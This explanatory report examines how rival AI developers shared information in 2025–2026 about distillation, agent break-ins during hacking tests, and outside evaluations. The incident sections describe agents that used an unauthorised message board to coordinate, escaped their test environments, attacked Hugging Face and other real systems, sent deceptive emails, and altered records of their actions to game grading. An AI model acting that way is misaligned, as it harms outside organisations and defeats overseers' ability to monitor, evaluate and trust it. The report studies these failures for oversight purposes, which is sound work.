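The clearest case of an incident leading rivals to share more began with adversarial distillation, which means covertly training a model on the answers of a rival's model, usually in breach of the terms of use. Ordinary distillation, in which a company trains smaller, cheaper models on the answers of its own stronger ones, is routine and not in dispute.

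OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. On 12 February 2026 it sent a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek in the memo of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work and described new, disguised methods of getting past its defences. Google published a report on distillation the same day. Anthropic made its accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on 23 February, and the Forum issued a brief on the subject the same day. Just Security reports that MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic counted.

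Those figures come from Anthropic's own account records, which outsiders cannot inspect. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Mahmood cites a paper in which DeepSeek described using external data to improve R1. But developers train on many kinds of external data, so the description is not an admission of what OpenAI alleges.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that by early April the three American companies were exchanging information through the Forum to detect such attempts. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) repeats Bloomberg's account without independently confirming it. Meserole discussed the dangers of distillation in his June testimony and asked for clearer legal guidance on it, but did not describe the exchange.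 There is no public information on how much the companies have shared or how many campaigns they have stopped as a result.

Developers would want each other's data because distillation can look like ordinary use. The Frontier Model Forum says distillers often ask a model to write out its reasoning on difficult problems, then save the question, reasoning and answer as training material. Others ask it to improve a piece of reasoning, or to mark another model's answers and explain the marks. Students, teachers and software companies make the same requests legitimately. Anthropic's totals average about 670 exchanges per fraudulent account, which a busy programmer might also reach. A developer that sees an unremarkable account on its own platform can be more confident that the account is being used for distillation if two rivals have caught the same group sending the same prompts.

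The companies' interests were also unusually well aligned. A cheap copy of Claude takes customers from OpenAI and Google as well as from Anthropic, so none of them gains much when a rival is copied. In the earlier worked example's terms, C was larger than G. q was high because the same groups were likely to target all three companies. S was low because a company that reports an attack on itself is describing someone else's misconduct, so it admits no negligence and gives a court little to use against it, apart from the antitrust question of whether rivals may act together against a competitor.

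The exchange on distillation did not require the companies to trust each other very much. After an accident like the one at Hugging Face, the developer with the most useful knowledge is the one at fault, and what it shares may be used in a lawsuit. The exchange is therefore good evidence that competing developers can work together as victims, but much weaker evidence that one of them would tell the others about its own mistakes.

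The timing also makes it less clear that an incident produced the sharing. OpenAI's concerns were more than a year old by April 2026, and the agreement, which covers information about threat actors, had existed for most of that time. Anthropic had received help from industry partners before it published in February. By the spring, however, three companies had publicly described the same problem within eleven days, so each knew that the others were affected and willing to say so. The exchange as reported still had a gap, because xAI, which Mahmood lists among the companies that have accused Chinese developers of distillation, is not in the Forum.

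### Does it protect the public or the business?

A sceptic could say the companies are defending their profits and calling it safety. US officials have estimated that unauthorised copying costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in lost profits, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026). The usual test for acceptable distillation is also commercial. Toner (2026) testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee that people largely accept researchers' use of distillation as long as the researchers are not building a competing model. That test would rule out a harmless copy that took customers from the original developer, but might allow a dangerous copy that nobody sold.

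The companies answer that a copy lacks the original model's safeguards. Meserole told Congress that state-linked attackers could use such copies against American infrastructure, and that anyone can misuse a copy once a developer releases it openly. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* also warns of military uses and argues that industry's own defences are necessary but will not be enough.

Evidence suggests that at least one accused developer has poor safeguards. In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that attackers with little skill got past its safeguards 98 to 100 percent of the time. A public jailbreak written for the previous model still worked unchanged. These results support the claim that a highly capable DeepSeek model is a public danger, but they do not show that distillation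 made it one. A developer can neglect safeguards on a model it trained entirely by itself, and the later test of Grok and Gemini suggests that American developers' safeguards are sometimes weak too.

Both motives are probably real, and the commercial one better explains why this exchange was easy to arrange. Sharing can serve the public even when companies do it for money, but that motive would be missing for dangers that threaten the public and not the members' revenue. The jailbreak collections that members exchanged suggest they do share some information about such dangers. Without counts, outsiders can't tell whether they do so regularly or only occasionally.

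Using an information exchange to catch DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax also gives those companies and American developers a reason not to share safety information with each other. All three companies build capable models whose failures could harm people anywhere.

### The Forum after July 2026

The break-ins were the first major test of the channel, and the Forum has said little about how members used it. In its May brief, the Forum promised more updates and lessons from the exchange in the coming months. In June, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page listed only three public statements about the channel, the latest being the May brief. By 10 September, the Forum's publications list had only one new item since the Hugging Face attack, a brief on AI agents and biological tools dated 31 July. Members may have exchanged a great deal in private, but a short statement that they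 had discussed the break-ins would not have revealed any secrets.

In November the Forum proposed a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, modelled on the one the software industry uses for security flaws (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The ratings take into account how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. The scale could make sharing between developers more useful.

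Anthropic had published a similar draft earlier in the year, after working on it with companies in Glasswing, its programme for giving defenders access to powerful models. Anthropic illustrates its scale with Log4Shell, a software flaw discovered in 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been serious, but would score zero today because every security scanner already detects it. With a shared scale, a company that receives fifty jailbreaks from its rivals could see which to fix first, and a developer would find it harder to dismiss a flaw that others consider severe.

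Some companies outside the Forum have joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which promotes open models for cyber defence. The chipmaker Nvidia launched the alliance days after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and cited the attack at the launch. The National (2026) lists Hugging Face and SpaceX, xAI's parent company, among the members. In June, Meserole urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels rather than build new institutions. But by September three of the Forum's founders, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, were planning a separate standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

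## What passed between companies when AI systems broke into outside systems in 2026?

OpenAI did not learn that its models had broken into Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. It found out partly by comparing evidence with Hugging Face. Over the next two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google also admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The companies' statements include enough dates to reconstruct most of what they told each other, apart from anything they exchanged privately through the Frontier Model Forum.

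### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

In its technical report on the break-in, OpenAI traces the first signs to May, when agents in training runs began leaving each other unauthorised messages. By 26 May, agents had also gained unintended internet access, and an internal team saw some of this around that time. Also on 26 May, agents in an unrelated run used leaked credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. OpenAI has no evidence connecting that episode with the July attack.

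A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff on duty linked the activity to a hacking test and advised that it did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI shut down its compromised copy of Artifactory, and the next day it told JFrog, the program's maker, about the flaw. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents left their test environment again on 8 July.

The computer industry has long had routines for reporting software flaws, and OpenAI reported this one quickly. But agents were also working together to get out of their tests, which any developer running similar tests would have wanted to know. OpenAI was in no position to warn anyone because the leaders of its July response did not realise that the agents had a shared message board, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Another OpenAI team had seen activity on the board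 in late May. Bert Dunn's warning before the Three Mile Island accident had similarly stayed inside Babcock & Wilcox. OpenAI now concedes that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

### How the two companies identified the attacker

AI agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face stopped them without finding out whose they were. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July, the company advised users to replace their access tokens and said it had reported the attack to law enforcement. It could not tell whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards disabled or a model that anyone can download.

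On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

While investigating another alert, on 19 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account at an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack on its systems. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. That day, OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were probably responsible for the attack, and it told the public on 21 July.

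Hugging Face knew which credentials the intruder had taken but not who the intruder was. OpenAI knew that its agents had those credentials, but did not know that the credentials came from the attack in the news. Both companies urgently needed to compare their findings to secure their own systems, and doing so carried little commercial risk.

In its first public statement, OpenAI said its own security team had discovered the anomalous activity. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but the dates in the technical report show that OpenAI linked its models to the attack with Hugging Face's help, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

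Hugging Face softened its tone after it learned who the attacker was. Five days after the company announced its complaint to law enforcement, its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said there had been no malicious intent. The Record noted that it was unclear whether the company would withdraw the complaint. By September the company was joking about the attack. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running list of these incidents, quotes a note in Hugging Face's security contact file that points AI agents to a public hacking benchmark and tells them there is "no need to hack us".

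Hugging Face had practical reasons to be friendly to OpenAI. It depended on OpenAI for the attacker's side of the record, and OpenAI had given it access to models with fewer restrictions. The attack also gave Hugging Face a good argument for its business, which is distributing open models. In the statement OpenAI published, Delangue said that AI safety would be solved "in the open".

### Who else heard about the attack

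OpenAI did not name the four other services whose owners it was notifying. Modal, a cloud company, told Reuters that the agents had got into an application run by one of its customers. Forlini noted that Hugging Face then amended its report to clarify that the agents had not compromised Modal's infrastructure. The correction mattered to Modal because a cloud company can lose customers if people wrongly believe its infrastructure was breached.

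The exchange with JFrog probably helped companies that had no connection with the incident. OpenAI reported further flaws to JFrog and helped it check the repairs. In its notes for the repaired version of Artifactory, JFrog credited OpenAI staff with finding eight flaws, according to Willison. Any other user could install that version and be safer without learning anything about how OpenAI's agents had behaved.

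Hugging Face probably also shared information with a frontier developer that had played no part in the attack. Forlini reported that the commercial models that had refused to help Hugging Face analyse the intrusion were Anthropic's. On 16 July Hugging Face said it was sharing its experience with the providers of those models. Anthropic therefore probably heard about a fault in its safeguards from Hugging Face before anyone knew that a rival had caused the attack.

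### One supplier and four developers

Anthropic searched its own test records and found three break-ins within a day, all during tests built by Irregular. It reported on 30 July that the two victims it had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins until it contacted them.

OpenAI's earlier admission had led Anthropic to run its own search, and Anthropic told Irregular about the results on 27 July. Irregular reviewed its logs and two days later informed OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also broken into a real website during one of Irregular's tests. It mentioned related incidents at other developers as well. OpenAI, which apparently had not known about the break-in, learned of it within eight days of its earlier admission. OpenAI (2026) made the case public on 4 August.

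This result is more encouraging than the free-riding models predict. Anthropic got a useful warning from OpenAI without having to give anything in return, as those models assume, but what it did with the warning also benefited OpenAI. Nobody had planned the exchange, and it worked only because both developers used the same supplier. A developer that ran all its hacking tests itself would have learned only what the others chose to publish.

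OpenAI's statement of 4 August also covered an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. In tests from 25 to 28 July, models took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The models invented online identities and sent deceptive emails, but as far as the institute knows, they did no harm. In one case, the OpenAI model used a credential that Anthropic's agent had left in public view. The institute found the activity on 28 July, stopped it within about an hour, and told OpenAI on 3 August.

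On 5 August, Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had entered another company's systems and changed them. Meta confirmed the break-in the same day. A spokesperson for Irregular said it was the "exact same" problem Anthropic had disclosed, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*.

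Google's case became public on 18 September, when the Wall Street Journal published a report that The Straits Times also ran as *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May during a test by Irregular. It reportedly took no information from them (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Google defended its silence since July by saying that the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it determined that the company was real. Anthropic, by contrast, published a case in which one of its own models had stopped for the same reason.

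### Whose mistake was it?

The companies described Irregular's part differently. OpenAI and Meta blamed a misconfiguration in Irregular's test environment. Anthropic described the problem as a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and said it would approach the fixes as if it were solely responsible. A source told Axios that the tests had internet access to make them realistic, but that Irregular and its customers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If so, the failure began with poor communication between them, and nobody checked the internet connection carefully enough to catch it.

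Irregular traced the issue to the single test scenario with the matching company name, while Anthropic described three break-ins in three different scenarios, only one of which involved the matching name. A developer that read only Irregular's account might have underestimated how many tests it needed to check.

Irregular served several rivals and owed each of them confidentiality, which put it in an awkward position. It had supposedly timed its August account to follow statements from all the customers involved, but Google's statement came several weeks after the account. Irregular evidently kept Google's secret, as a customer would expect, but it left readers with the impression that the list of affected developers was complete.

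Nevertheless, a shared supplier was the company most likely to spot this problem. Irregular found that models attacked real systems in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic at first found six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At rates this low, a single developer could easily see none. Ordinary security monitoring helped little because almost everything a model does in a hacking test looks like an attack. Irregular also typically had to return results within 48 to 72 hours, which left little time to read long records.

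### Could a private warning have prevented the later cases?

OpenAI was the first to disclose, but most of the cases disclosed later had already happened by then. The order of the disclosures makes it look as though an earlier warning could have prevented them.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer learned of it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | 9 September |
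| Anthropic, first three cases | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Google, three companies | May | July | 18 September |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| OpenAI, Irregular test | Before 30 July | 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta, Irregular test | Before 30 July | Late July | 5 August |
| OpenAI, UK institute's test | 25–28 July | 3 August | 4 August |

OpenAI and Meta gave no dates for the break-ins during Irregular's tests. Irregular says it had fixed the problem before Anthropic's announcement on 30 July, so the break-ins must have happened before then, possibly months before.

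In January an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems during a test built by the same partner as the others. A warning about this case could have prevented more than any other warning, but neither Anthropic nor the partner noticed the attack at the time. If they had, they could have checked for open internet connections before Anthropic's April case and Google's in May. Anthropic found the January case only in August because its July search had missed a set of records, which staff found while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no further cases as serious.

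Google's case probably also left evidence in May. If Gemini stopped because it had concluded that a company was real, the test record should contain that conclusion. Google did not learn of the case for about two months. In these cases, better monitoring would have helped more than a better channel between companies, because the companies had nothing to share until somebody read the records.

If OpenAI had privately told other developers what it was seeing after the alert of 27 June or 5 July, Anthropic might have found its first three cases two to three weeks sooner, since it needed only one day to find them once it started looking. Its victims could then have secured their systems earlier. But a warning could not have prevented the January, April and May break-ins, which were already over, and OpenAI could have protected Hugging Face just by keeping its own tests switched off.

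The British institute's tests are the exception, because they began after both OpenAI and Anthropic knew they had a problem. Anthropic suspended its hacking tests on 23 July and had identified its three cases by the 24th. The institute started its tests on the 25th, with live internet access and with Mythos 5, the model behind one of those cases. Anthropic's 30 July account mentions notices to Irregular, the victims and the team behind a public software registry, but none to other testers. A call to the institute on 24 July might have led it to restrict internet access then, as it has done since.

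That isn't certain, because Anthropic believed at the time that the cause was an accidental internet connection, whereas the institute had connected its tests to the internet on purpose. Staff at Anthropic may therefore not have seen the relevance. The institute also went ahead even though it could have read OpenAI's public statement four days before it started. Still, this is the only case in the table where a developer knew something in time that might have helped, and the party that needed it was a government tester, not a rival.

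Later discoveries fit the same pattern. In September outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public store of software for programmers, and had used public wikis to exchange messages. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found activity by OpenAI's agents on its sites. Willison dates the attack on RubyGems and the start of the wiki activity to May. OpenAI's disclosures in July and August had set off searches, but people outside the company still found some of its agents' activity.

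### What rivals and researchers wanted to know

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI said little about why its models had behaved as they did. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that those asking for more within three days included John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at a rival AI company, Thinking Machines. Schulman called for a detailed transcript and wanted to know whether the agent in charge had been aware that the agents under it were hacking. A developer building similar systems needs the answer to decide which agents to watch. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, asked for "far more details" and for companies to reveal how they use AI internally.

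Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, posted a list of 13 points to investigate. By 29 July OpenAI had arranged for METR and Redwood to examine the models' behaviour, and Greenblatt was one of the three examiners. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and took no payment from OpenAI.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but most of those active on the board at its height joined quickly, reasoning that it would help the others.

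OpenAI said in July that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test, but Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the test was scored. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scoring system would reject answers obtained by cheating. Agents also tried to alter the records of what they had done, and succeeded in parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

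A rival that accepted OpenAI's July explanation might have responded by hiding its test answers more carefully. After reading the investigation, it would also have reason to ask whether its models were trying to deceive their graders and whether its own test records were reliable. Researchers also said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

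OpenAI limited the investigation mainly to 7–13 July. It excluded its own response and the warning signs from the May training runs, the events that bear most directly on whether it could have warned others sooner. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text, although the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say otherwise. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's technical report before it came out and did not check its claims, so OpenAI's dates for the early warnings are unverified.

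*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that the company also withheld the instructions it had given the agents, which other developers could have used. Anthropic thought that its own models would probably have stayed off the internet if their instructions had clearly stated which systems were part of the exercise. It also published the transcript of its most worrying case, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package, so that others could build on its analysis. A developer can test its own models against a real transcript, which it can't do with a summary.

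Anthropic gave METR a wider brief than OpenAI had. Its agreement with METR covers an initial eight weeks, which the two can extend, and lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins. Anthropic discovered the January case while preparing for METR's investigation, before it began.

### Did companies follow an example or expect exposure?

Anthropic said it had started its review in response to OpenAI's disclosure, and praised OpenAI for publishing. That suggests OpenAI's openness encouraged Anthropic's. But a company might also disclose because it expects the story to come out anyway and would rather tell it first.

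The likelihood of being found out explains OpenAI's admission of 21 July well. Hugging Face had announced the attack, gone to law enforcement, and found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long. OpenAI made its 4 August announcement on the day the British institute published its own findings, and five days after Anthropic had described the problem in Irregular's tests. By then, Reuters reported, a group of Republican state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face break-in, which made it risky to leave things out.

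Meta and Google confirmed their cases only after journalists had the story. Fortune credits The Information with being first to report Meta's case, and Google had kept its case private for about seven weeks when the Wall Street Journal approached it. Neither company can be said to have followed a rival's example, because both waited even though they had several to follow.

Anthropic's announcement of 30 July is harder to explain by the risk of exposure. The two victims it had reached had noticed nothing, and no journalist is known to have had the story. Irregular and those victims knew by the time Anthropic published, so it could no longer be sure of keeping the incidents secret, but they knew only because Anthropic had searched for incidents and told them. It may have expected officials and customers to ask whether its models had done the same as OpenAI's. But if it had not searched 141,006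 records, it could have truthfully answered that it knew of no such case.

Anthropic also used the announcement to compare itself favourably with OpenAI. Among other differences, it said that it had found the cases through its own review, and that its models had used an open connection while OpenAI's had exploited an unknown flaw. It described its cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a model's tendency to act as its developers intend. A developer that discloses soon after a rival can limit the contagion effect by admitting a problem, and still hope to gain customers by making that problem look smaller than the rival's.

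In September Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. After a longer study, it judged that its models had been reckless and had dismissed strong evidence that they were attacking real systems. It said it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models had written about their own beliefs. No journalist had forced the correction, and it made Anthropic look worse. The correction also helped rivals, because a developer that relied on the July account would have disconnected its tests from the internet and seen less reason to change how it trained its models.

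The two readings may explain different decisions. OpenAI's example seems to have persuaded Anthropic to look for break-ins, and Anthropic's findings then reached OpenAI, Meta and Google privately through Irregular within days. But most of the companies seem to have decided whether to tell the public based on who else already knew. Google had learned of its break-ins through the same supplier as OpenAI, at about the same time. It believed that its models had done no harm, so it had less to admit than Anthropic, but it still said nothing until a newspaper asked.

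## Do evaluations across company lines survive disputes between the companies?

In June and July 2025, a year before the break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI called the exercise the first major one of its kind. The companies published the results together on 27 August, although Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's commercial access to its Claude models earlier that month. The timing makes the exercise a small test of whether rivals can keep safety work separate from a commercial dispute.

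### How the two companies tested each other

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. All six were already on the market, and OpenAI (2025) ran its tests through the public API, the interface that customers' own programs use. Each company also relaxed some of the safeguards surrounding its models so that they would not interfere with the tests, which it would not have done for an ordinary customer.

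Both companies used tests they had already built for their own models. OpenAI checked whether Claude put its operator's instructions ahead of a user's, resisted jailbreaks, made up facts, or schemed, which includes lying and deliberately underperforming. Anthropic put OpenAI's models in simulated situations that encouraged them to help with misuse, flatter the user, commit sabotage or protect themselves from being shut down, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Anthropic ran 50 automated investigations on each model, according to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of its report.

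Neither company's models came out clearly safer. When OpenAI hid a password in the instructions and tried to trick the models into revealing it, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. On factual questions without web access, the Claude models refused to answer as much as 70 percent of the time, so they made few false statements. In a test about real people's biographies, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models but also made up more information.

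To measure scheming, OpenAI ran 13 scenarios 100 times each. In one, a model gets an impossible programming task and is tested on whether it falsely claims to have finished. On average, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 schemed least, while OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Opus 4 with reasoning on did worse. There was almost no difference between the two companies' models.

Anthropic found that none of the models was seriously misaligned. It judged o3 better behaved than its own Opus 4 on most measures, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than comparable Claude models to help with harmful requests. According to Techzine, this help included detailed instructions for making drugs.

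Each company published results that favoured its rival. OpenAI, for example, reported that Claude did slightly better than o3 when a user's request conflicted with the operator's instructions. A company interested only in marketing would have left such results out.

OpenAI also found a fault in its own automatic grader. Its main jailbreak test disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways, and the grader scored the answers. Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. When staff read the answers, they concluded that most of the gap came from the grader, which often marked a tactful refusal as a failure. The grader made this mistake with every model, but more often with Claude. A company that tests only its own models can easily miss such a fault, because it sees only how those models refuse.

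The exercise had limits. OpenAI had developed many of its tests by looking for weaknesses in its own models, so it warned against strict comparisons. It had also released GPT-5 by the time the reports came out, which made Anthropic's findings less urgent. Because both companies tested only released models from the outside, they could not have found the kind of problem that led to the Hugging Face break-in, which involved an internal model and a poorly isolated test environment.

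### The loss of commercial access

On 1 August 2025, news came out that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic had learned that OpenAI's engineers were using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, ahead of the launch of GPT-5, and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service" (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). OpenAI said it was disappointed, and that testing rivals' models was standard industry practice and helped to improve safety.

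Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, according to The American Bazaar. This exception would be hard to apply because OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare the models at coding, writing and safety all at once. Anthropic would have to guess the purpose of each request, since a test of whether Claude writes secure code looks much the same whether the tester wants to prevent harm or to build a better programming tool.

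The joint evaluation survived the dispute, but the dispute put little pressure on it. The companies had finished testing by the end of July and only had to publish. Withdrawing at that point would have saved neither much work and would have looked bad. Techzine reports that both sides described the dispute as unrelated to the tests.

The 2025 dispute was also fairly mild, as it concerned the terms of a service that OpenAI was buying. A lawsuit like the one xAI brought against OpenAI would be a harder test, since lawyers often tell the staff of opposing companies to stop talking to each other. The 2025 case is better evidence that safety teams can stay on good terms while their employers quarrel. In *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, published the same day as the results, Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic both said they wanted more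 joint testing, including on future models.

More than a year later, neither company appears to have published a second joint exercise. This doesn't necessarily mean the quarrel did lasting damage. The two companies were reportedly exchanging information about distillation by April 2026. Anthropic had also expected from the start that coordinated exercises would remain a small part of its testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*.

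Anthropic has also found ways to study rivals' models without a partner. Its *Alignment Science Blog* lists both a July 2026 study of several developers' models and Petri, a free tool in which AI agents set up test situations for other models. Any developer can run Petri on its own models without asking Anthropic, so a rival can use Anthropic's methods even during a dispute between the two companies, although this doesn't show the rival what happens inside Anthropic.

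### One evaluator, several rivals

An outside evaluator that works with several developers is an indirect channel between them. In February and March 2026, METR, which later investigated the Hugging Face break-in, assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. Few developers would give a competitor this much access. Except where the report noted otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

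METR has also seen defences that a rival could not test from outside. It says one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Other developers also need to monitor their agents, so they would benefit from knowing what kinds of attack worked.

In September 2026, after the break-ins, Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment. On 15 October it announced that METR staff had begun working inside the company with what it called employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff are involved and that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace. METR will publish its conclusions. Anthropic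 cannot veto a report, but it can require narrow redactions of sensitive material.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting company Accenture. Both have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face. If the talks succeed, a company that distributes competing open models would be evaluating a frontier developer from within, which would be much closer to direct cooperation between rivals than METR's work is.

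### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a good deal from conversations with employees, and a dispute over such conversations became public in October 2026. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026).

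Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The company says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages. A company that gives evaluators access to secret models needs rules about what its staff may tell them, and an employee could break those rules with good intentions. OpenAI kept working with METR and named it as one of its new assessors five weeks later. That is consistent with OpenAI's claim that it did not object to outside scrutiny itself, but also with a wish to control how the scrutiny happens.

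Even if OpenAI was right, other employees may have become more cautious. Someone who notices a worrying result and isn't sure whether they may tell an evaluator now has a strong reason to keep quiet. Written permission, like that in Anthropic's agreement with METR on the 2026 incidents, would remove the doubt.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Anthropic's September promise with a similar one, and spoke of giving independent evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, which builds tools for examining how models behave; and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that the assessors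 will publish independently, within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The delays are partly to allow time for repairs. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that in September, OpenAI had listed time to fix problems before publication among the principles it wanted assessors to follow. Security researchers often give companies time to repair a flaw too, because publishing it sooner helps attackers. But another developer with the same flaw stays exposed during the delay unless someone warns it privately.

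Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one agreement in detail. Transluce staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to examine the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating. They can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and read many transcripts from earlier training and testing. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether they may see anything more. It pays for computing but does not pay Transluce.

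Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found one of those models behaving like the model behind the Hugging Face break-in, it could not tell other developers.

Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. Transluce can also take disagreements to the committee. Its report will list the requests for access that OpenAI refused and state whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. Readers can use this to judge how far to trust the report, even when OpenAI has removed the underlying evidence from it.

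Transluce says that its access is not "employee-like". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

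People on an approved list at least know that they may talk, which could prevent another dispute like the one in October. But a company cannot always predict who will know something important. A list drawn up in July might have left out the OpenAI team that had noticed the agents' message board, whereas assessors reading Slack might have come across any discussion of it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Both companies had also signed a White House accord that commits them to working with outside evaluators or auditors, and he thinks OpenAI has plausibly met that weaker commitment.

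### What reaches a rival

A competitor is a knowledgeable tester with good reason to look for faults, but the company being tested will usually give it little more access than any customer gets. Evaluators inside a company can read the records of a failed test or study a model before its release, which makes it easier for them to find the causes of an incident. Their public reports may leave out some of what they know, because the company has a say in what they publish.

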